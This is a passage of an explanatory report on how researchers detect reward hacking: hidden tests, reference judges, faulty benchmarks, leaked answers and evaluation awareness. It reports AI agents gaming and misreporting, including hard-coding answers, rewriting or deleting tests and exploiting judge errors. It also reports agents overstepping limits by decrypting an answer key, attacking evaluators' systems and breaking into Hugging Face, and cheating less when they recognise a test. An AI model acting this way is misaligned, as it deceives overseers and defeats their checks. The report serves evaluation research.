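| Made an honest attempt at a general solution | 258 | 4 |
| Used a shortcut that does not work in general | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded answers to visible tests | 0 | 2 |

In the remaining six cases, Gemini CLI had deleted or altered the test files, usually as if tidying up, but its programs were correct.

No hard-coded program passed the hidden tests, but three shortcuts did, all by Claude Code. One of Claude Code's shortcuts computed the correct answer for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. Such a program can pass if 0 is the right answer in most of a problem's large tests, both visible and hidden.

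Four of the nine programs that failed a hidden test were honest attempts. Three of these were too slow and one missed an unusual case. The hidden tests correctly detected faults in all nine programs, but treating a failure as proof of gaming would have been wrong nearly half the time.

Another 27 programs contained shortcuts or hard-coded answers but failed even the visible tests. Most attempts to game these problems were unsuccessful, so researchers who examine only passing programs will undercount these attempts.

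The AI judge, GPT-5, did better than the hidden tests. It read each problem and the submitted program without seeing the tests. On the 145 sound problems, it wrongly flagged one program. As far as Gabor and colleagues know, it missed no gaming. They conclude that hidden tests added little to the judge, though the tests could serve as a cheap first filter in a large study.

This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because people reviewed the programs that a judge or another automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest. A program that passed the hidden tests and also fooled the judges would probably count as honest. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which AI judges did substantially worse on large software projects than on LiveCodeBench problems.

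### Gaming or inability

An agent whose program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may have gamed the tests or just made a mistake. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Countdown-Code* that this result alone is not evidence of reward hacking. One program in their study checked whether its input was one of the two lists in the visible tests, returned the expected answer if so, and otherwise returned 0. Another added up how long a series of poisonings lasted and gave wrong answers when they overlapped, but none overlapped in the visible tests. Both passed the visible tests without solving the problem, but only the first exploited the tests.

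An honest but imperfect programmer can produce a large gap between visible and hidden test scores. Suppose every feature passes its own visible test but works only 95% of the time in combination with others. A hidden test that combines eight features then succeeds about 66% of the time, so the gap is 34 points without any gaming. If each feature works 90% of the time in combination, the gap is 57 points.

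In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, although their visible scores were almost the same. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to hack more. But weaker models would also have larger gaps if they were simply worse at making features work together.

SpecBench also reports results for a program that nobody had tuned to the benchmark's visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the program, a 186,000-line compiler called Claude's C Compiler, under human supervision, and its developers had checked it against a different collection of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on tests with invalid programs, which a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The developers' own tests contained only valid programs.

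Zhao and colleagues count this gap of 14.5 points as reward hacking too, because the developers had optimised against an incomplete set of tests. But it cannot be a sign of tuning to SpecBench's visible tests. It exposes a missing requirement, much like an attribute that designers leave out of an objective. (Half of the hidden tests came from the collection that the developers had used, so for this compiler they were not really held out.)

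In some set-ups, a gap between visible and hidden test results does prove gaming. In the main experiment of Khalifa and colleagues, a model has to combine several numbers to reach a target, for instance 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. It can edit both the file for its formula and the file containing the visible test. Unless edited, the visible test rejects every wrong formula. A hidden check compares the formula with the original puzzle. An honest mistake fails both, so if a formula passes the visible test but fails the hidden check, the model must have tampered with something. One trained model rewrote the test so that it always accepted. Another changed the target from 57 to 175, a number it could reach.

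In the same experiment, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, kept those that passed the visible test, and trained smaller models on them. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one of the smaller models cheated on over 96% of puzzles. When they used the exact check to remove the cheats from the training examples, the model hardly ever cheated in later training and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

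On ordinary coding problems, where no exact check was available, a small language model was used to label which programs had exploited the visible tests. Its labels matched people's on 75–97% of programs, depending on the model and the problems. Among one model's programs that passed the visible tests, the share labelled as hacks rose from 4% to 41% after the training on puzzles. Counting all programs that failed hidden tests would have mixed these hacks with ordinary bugs.

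Inability can also lead to gaming. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text versions of games such as Wordle and recorded whenever a model used one. Across most of the models and games, cheating became more common as the game became harder. They ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, so the rate for each combination is uncertain. But if the trend holds, both gaming and inability should produce a larger gap on harder tasks.

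Showing the agent more tests can help to distinguish a lack of incentive from a lack of ability. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could already make the features work together but had no incentive to. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, so the combinations in those tasks were probably too difficult for the agent. The database result is less impressive than it looks because the task has only 11 hidden tests, so a fall of 26 points is about three tests.

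The reason an agent failed a hidden test affects what its developers should do next, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants working software. If the agent was not able to do the work, its developers could divide the task into smaller parts or use a better model. If it exploited the tests, they need better tests and should look harder at whatever else it has written. They will usually have to read the code to find out which happened.

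### Tests of the same kind and of a different kind

Hiding a random share of the existing tests works well for catching memorised answers and allows researchers to use the usual statistics for overfitting. But a small sample can miss failures. If researchers hide ten tests, a program that handles 90% of the pool correctly has a 35% chance of passing them all. If the whole pool contains few large inputs, a program that fails on large inputs may pass no matter how many tests the researchers hide.

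Hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones can find faults that the visible tests miss. In the study by Gabor and colleagues, only 3% of the programs that passed the visible tests failed a hidden one, whereas Zhao and colleagues found gaps of over 40 points with Claude Code. This is only a rough comparison, because the tasks and models also differed. Even so, the lookup-table compiler was the only one of Zhao and colleagues' main examples that hiding a random share of single-feature tests would certainly have caught. The database that could not combine its features would probably have passed.

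Failures are harder to interpret when the hidden tests are of a different kind from the visible ones, because they may also be harder or measure something else. For example, in an earlier version of the SpecBench study, agents had to speed up small routines that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the agent improved the visible score without improving the hidden one, and the researchers counted all of these as reward hacking.

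Some may have been real improvements that made no practical difference. If a routine takes up 1% of a training run, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5% of the time, which could be lost in measurement noise. The researchers also set ten puzzles, such as scheduling and packing, in which the hidden score came from a larger set of the same kind of cases. On these puzzles, 46.8% of runs improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. This is easier to interpret as overfitting, because both scores measured the same thing.

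### When the tests themselves are wrong

A hidden test can also fail a correct program. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems in their set whose tests rejected correct answers or contradicted the problem. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. The simplest input has a vast number of valid pairs, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. Nobody could guess that pair from the problem, so an agent can pass only by copying it from the visible tests.

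The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at the faulty problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the sound ones. Three of those nine programs also passed the hidden tests. The sample is small, and it is debatable whether copying an arbitrary but correct answer counts as gaming. Still, the difference in rates is so large that a few faulty problems could dominate a study's estimate of how often agents cheat.

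Faulty tests are common in larger benchmarks too. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects, and the model must write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests check the fix, and the projects' programmers wrote these with one particular solution in mind. Others check that the rest of the software still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the engineers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

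*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500. OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve these problems consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate does not apply to all 500 problems, because faulty tests cause failures and so are bound to be more common among problems that a model fails. But even if every problem outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed.

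In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

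Testing a model for something its instructions leave out is unfair to the model, but a validation goal in Gillen's scheme does the same thing. If the model failed, Gillen would rewrite the instructions, which would have been right in the case of the missing bugs, whereas a benchmark records the failure as the model's.

Passing some of these faulty tests suggested that a model had already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled the setting from the project's release notes in its chain of thought. Several companies' models could reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes cutting off agents' network access and deleting each project's later history, in case agents try to look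 up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since leaked answers can make its rivals look better.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

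The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks, so they failed about 144. Even if all those failures were among the 200 tasks that the AI agents judged broken, the models must have passed the other 56. Some of these passes may have been undeserved, because broken tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. The engineers most often chose excessive leniency as the fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents chose it for 4.1%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites a study of SWE-bench results in which wrong fixes that passed the tests had inflated success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

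Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also found errors in SWE-bench Pro. It reviewed 30 random tasks from each benchmark, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the audit found SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it checked.

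*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI agent read the tasks' grading code and looked for wrong solutions that would pass. For 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the official fix still got full marks after one of its parts was removed. Unless those parts were unnecessary, the tests would accept incomplete work.

When a program's output doesn't match the expected answer, people tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) presents a benchmark for reviving old software, whose developers found 28 defects in their own tests and reference material. Of these, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. In all but one case, the developers had at first attributed the discrepancy to the model. They suggest comparing several programs that were generated separately. If the programs agree with one another but not with the expected answer, the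 expected answer should be checked first. This works less well when a single model has written all the programs, because it may have misread the task in the same way each time.

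## Independent judges kept out of training

Researchers can check a coding agent's program by running it on tests hidden from the agent. No such test exists for a good answer to a medical question, so developers often take the training reward from a learned judge, a model that scores another model's answers. Many learned judges are reward models, trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Every learned judge makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours answers that get higher scores because of those mistakes.

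To detect whether a model is exploiting the mistakes of the judge that scores it in training, developers can keep a second judge, called a reference judge, out of training. At intervals during the run, both judges score the same outputs. A constant difference between their scores means little, since one judge may be stricter. But if the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting mistakes that the reference judge does not make.

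The gap between the training score and the reference score can also widen harmlessly. In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, for example, true quality still rises, but more slowly than the training score. A fall in the reference score is a much worse sign than a widening gap.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two scores separate as optimisation continues. Tracking the true quality of the answers would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against one proxy judge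 at a time, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection.

They measured optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those it gave at the start. Their distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score *R*, which starts at zero, followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

for best-of-N selection and

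*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

for reinforcement learning. Roughly, *α* is the early gain per unit of distance, and *β* is how quickly further optimisation erodes it.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, although the proxy judge's score keeps rising. With best-of-N selection, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, choosing the best of about 1,400 answers gives the highest gold score, and choosing among 200 billion would wipe out the whole gain. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

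Bigger proxy judges had a smaller *β*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the judges on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design, with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxy judges of up to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support, and found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

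√(min(log *M*, *K*)),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and may start to exploit the judge. Collecting more data raises this limit only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

In both experiments, the gold judge is right by definition, so any disagreement is the proxy judge's mistake. A reference judge would not have this advantage in practice. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the difference between the gold judge's labels and what people actually want. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

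### A reference panel for medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a reference panel that could make mistakes. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that might include naming a drug's side effects. A training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

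Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the model being trained answered the same 300 held-out questions in each subject. The researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not 25 steps earlier, then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

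| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel majority before training | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The shares in the last column are for individual criteria, so they do not mean that 65% of the answers were bad. They are also conservative, because a criterion counted as rejected only if no panel member accepted it.

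A high share can come from ordinary judging errors rather than gaming. Suppose the model meets 50 new criteria and the judge wrongly credits 20 others. The share is then 29%. If genuine progress slows to 10 new criteria and the errors stay at 20, the share rises to 67%. Ordinary error could explain the low, flat shares under the strong judge and part of the rise under the weak one.

But random errors would not raise the weak judge's total score, because they disappear from one check to the next about as often as they appear. That score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off, which looks like exploitation.

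Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. During training with the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller one. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

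### New questions and new judges

Developers sometimes hold back questions from training but let the training judge mark the answers. This can reveal overfitting to the training questions, such as when the model gives a memorised answer that does not suit a new question. It cannot reveal that the model is exploiting the judge's errors, because the judge makes the same errors on new questions. For example, if the judge gives credit for a confident tone, it will also do so on questions the model has never seen.

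The training judge's scores can be misleading even on held-out questions. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, all the checks used held-out questions, yet the training judge's scores were highest at or very near the end of every run. In the runs trained with the weak judge, the panel's scores had peaked around the middle. A new judge that marked only answers to training questions could miss overfitting to those questions, so developers need new questions as well as a new judge.

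*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used the same judge for its 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a program comes with a formal specification. The judge was Dafny's verifier, which tries to prove that the program meets its specification for every possible input. A program that passed earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1.

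The average held-out reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, when the training reward reached 0.752. The final gap of 0.21 between training and held-out reward suggests overfitting to the training tasks. The fall in held-out reward is weaker evidence, since chance could easily produce a change of that size with 265 tasks. The peak was also the highest of about 100 measurements, so luck probably inflated it.

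These figures did not indicate that the model was also gaming the specifications. Tan found this by reading the logged outputs for five held-out tasks. One task described a packing problem, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

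Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was correct to pass them. But the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks and had the same weaknesses, so the tricks worked on them too. A few ordinary hidden tests with known answers would have caught the program that returned 0, but not the one that called the helper function, because its answers were right.

Tan then built a new set of tasks, filtering out those with the weakest specifications, and the best held-out reward was only 0.247. The new set also drew on more sources and left out the easiest tasks, so gaming probably explains only part of the difference.

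### When to stop training

Developers can use a reference judge for early stopping. When the scores it gives begin to fall, they stop the run and go back to the best saved version of the model. Choosing among 20 or so saved versions leaves little room for overfitting to the reference judge, but revising the reward after each disappointing score leaves much more. In both cases, developers need another judge for a fair final score.

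*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested, only in simulation, a rule that stops a run once its held-out score has fallen twice in a row. In 60% of the simulated runs with a learned judge, the model gamed its reward, and the true score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, the true score kept rising. The rule used a noisy version of the true score, taken after every 15% of a run.

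EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the gaming runs and 1.5% of the sound ones. A cruder rule, which stopped every run at a fixed point if it used a learned judge, also stopped 64.5% of the sound runs. When Zhang and colleagues made the scores very noisy, EvalStop caught only 70% of the gaming runs, and 19% of its alarms were false. More frequent checks caught gaming earlier. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the usual interval.

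The simulation is a favourable test of the rule, because the simulated runs contain exactly the pattern the rule is designed to detect. In a real run, the true score may level off without clearly falling. A sound run that improves slowly may also trigger a false alarm. If the true score is flat and the errors are independent, three scores in a row are in descending order one time in six. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the rule on records of real training runs.

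Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a stopping rule that relies on a limit on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true one, measured as an angle, instead of a held-out judge. They describe a policy, meaning a system's way of choosing actions, by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a matching list of what each action is worth. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the policy's total reward. Each reward function can then be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the angle is measured between two such arrows. If the angle is zero, the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

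Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most *θ*. The rule stops training as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance the policy moves) < sin *θ* × (length of the proxy's arrow).

The proxy reward rises fastest when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually the policy reaches the limit of what is possible and has to turn, so the proxy reward rises more slowly. Once the policy is moving at more than 90° − *θ* to the proxy's direction, it may be moving at more than 90° to the true reward's direction, which would make the true reward fall. Training therefore stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate if *θ* is 30°, or less than 87% of that rate if *θ* is 60°.

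Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle, and most of these would have kept rising. If the actual angle is larger than the developers assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

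EvalStop waits for a fall, which is acceptable in ordinary training because developers can return to a saved version. Karwowski and colleagues' rule makes more sense where even a brief fall would do damage. But it may still require a trusted judge, because one way they suggest estimating the angle is to ask experts to evaluate the true reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This signal needs neither a judge nor a known angle, and it shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric.

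### Judges that share a blind spot

A reference judge cannot expose mistakes that the training judge also makes. If both overrate long answers, training makes the answers longer, both scores rise and the gap between them stays small. Adding more judges does not help if they all have the same limitation. Ten people watching the simulated hand through the same camera would all have thought it was gripping the object.

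Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from different companies, but this does not rule out shared mistakes. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. On a separate set of answers, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, and the strong training judge scored 80. Human experts agree with one another about as much, so these scores do not show that the models were wrong. But they give little reason to think that the panel was better than the strong judge it was checking.

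The two training judges also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected. In 36% of all cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a vague or related point in place of the exact one. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these mistakes come from the difficulty of marking against a rubric. If so, the panel may make some of them too.

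Judges that otherwise differ can also miss the same faults if they share a rubric. In medicine, the strong judge's scores and the panel's stayed close throughout training. With the rubric, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original answers on 78.4%. They rated the new answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out. A reference judge therefore needs its own instructions as well as its own training.

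Better judges are usually more expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that cheaper, earlier and more frequent verdicts tend to be less credible. Human verdicts come closest to the intended task but are slow and costly. A robot's own measure of its uncertainty costs almost nothing but is only indirectly related to how well the robot did the task. Developers may have to train with a cheap judge and save the expensive one for a sample of the outputs.

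Wan and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a verifier is reliable report enough for others to check the claim, and they propose nine metrics for this. Researchers have validated verifiers by comparing verifier scores with human labels on a fixed set of examples, measuring how well a robot performs after training with the verifier, and searching for inputs that the verifier scores wrongly.

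Searching for wrong scores seems especially useful with a reference judge, because training against a judge amounts to such a search. GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement in medicine was measured on the untrained model's answers, before anything had selected for the judge's mistakes. Developers should also read some of the outputs, since Tan needed only five tasks to find gaming that didn't show in the reward curves.

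## Systems that recognise or reach the check

A held-out set works only while the system has no access to it. Answers can leak onto the web or into training data, and an agent with tools may be able to reach the answers or the scoring program during the test. In both cases, a pass no longer shows that the system can do the task. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Its work may then be genuine, but a pass shows only how it behaves when it detects a test.

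### Leaked answers

Suppose the answers to 10% of a benchmark's questions are on the web and every model finds them. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided scores 64%, and one that can answer 20% scores 28%. The leak raises the weaker model's score more, which narrows the gap between the two from 40 points to 36.

Anthropic measured the effect of real leaks on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, identifies 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions, but only 5 answers were correct on the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The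 leaks barely changed the average scores, although 9 of the 22 flagged answers were not correct once the leaks were blocked.

Most of the leaks came from ordinary sources, such as papers and blog posts, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's own account. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Replacing a few leaked questions would not have prevented this, because the model had found the answers to the whole set.

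Leaks can inflate scores far more when solutions are easy to find. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Some models searched the web for published solutions and others read answer files in the test system, and the scores alone did not distinguish these passes from honest ones.

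Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, contrasts his result with an audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks. The comparable figure in his study is about 15%, the share of all runs that ended in a dishonest pass, rather than 37%. This is still far higher than NIST's figure. The choice of models, their access to the web and the thoroughness of the auditors could all contribute to the difference.

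### Reaching the answers or the scorer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyber attacks in simulated environments. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters and follow rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking these rules, or going outside the scope of the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label does not necessarily imply intent to deceive.

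AISI examined 475 runs from each of five models, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) confirms, and all five models tried to cheat in some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
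| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures include failed attempts, and they are lower bounds because the automatic monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. However, a modest trend would be hard to detect with only five models from two companies.

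When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The models' chains of thought often contained nothing about the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In one evaluation, AISI made a mistake in the set-up that left the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

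AISI found cheating in tests designed for another purpose. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, was designed to measure it directly. It has ten categories of task. In most, the agent gets a hard assignment that calls for honest work, along with a clue that leads to a ready-made answer. The agent may follow ordinary clues, and it cheats only if it tries to use what it should not. For example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven failures, it found a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next step.

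The table shows cheating rates, as percentages, for five of the nine agents in four of the ten categories. The last column gives each agent's average over all ten.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
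| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

(An earlier range of 48.2% to 81.5%, in Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), comes from a list that had GPT-6 Astra as its most honest model, so it evidently did not yet include Claude Opus 5.5's result.)

The overall figures are much higher than AISI's, but CheatBench tempts every agent to cheat, so they are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also depend heavily on the set-up. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs on average with Meta's own harness (the software that lets a model use tools) and in 97% with a general-purpose one. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions made cheating much rarer.

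The benchmark relies on expectations that the instructions often leave unstated. Phan and colleagues argue that people also rely on unstated expectations, since an interviewer doesn't list every way to cheat. This is reasonable, but some of the cheating may still come from misreading what the user would allow. When Phan and colleagues added an explicit reminder, such as an instruction to submit one's own work, cheating often fell substantially but didn't disappear.

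Older models found fewer of the planted clues. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exploited the clues they found less than three newer models did. A test that was safe with last year's agents may therefore be unsafe with this year's, even if nobody has leaked anything.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor, according to Phan and colleagues.

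If agents have stolen the answers, new questions restore the test, but agents that have learned how the scorer works can use that knowledge on new questions too.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is in a test, undermines a check only if the system would behave differently elsewhere. Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where an agent voiced a suspicion that someone was testing its honesty than in other runs. But an agent may be more likely to voice suspicion once it has noticed the bait, which makes the two groups of runs hard to compare. An agent can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

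An experiment in November 2026 avoided this difficulty by changing what the model was told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to the start of the prompt for a task with a planted shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post that assumed models did not yet adjust their behaviour in this way.

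peralice describes the work as very tentative and done in a couple of days. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only the change that had seemed most telling in the earlier experiments. The added line is very obvious and unlike anything a model would normally see. The original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid". After a comment from a reader, Tim Hua, peralice was no longer sure this was true and changed the title.

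The model may also have inferred that the shortcut was off limits from the line's statement that a benchmark measures behaviour. Phan and colleagues' reminders reduced cheating without mentioning a test. A comparison with a line that forbids the shortcut but doesn't mention a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

If recognition is the explanation, a check can seriously underestimate how often a model cheats in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it recognises a test and 34% when it does not, and it recognises 80% of its developers' tests. The developers will measure a rate of about 12%, but the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, will be 34%. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the 12% figure without bringing it closer to 34%.

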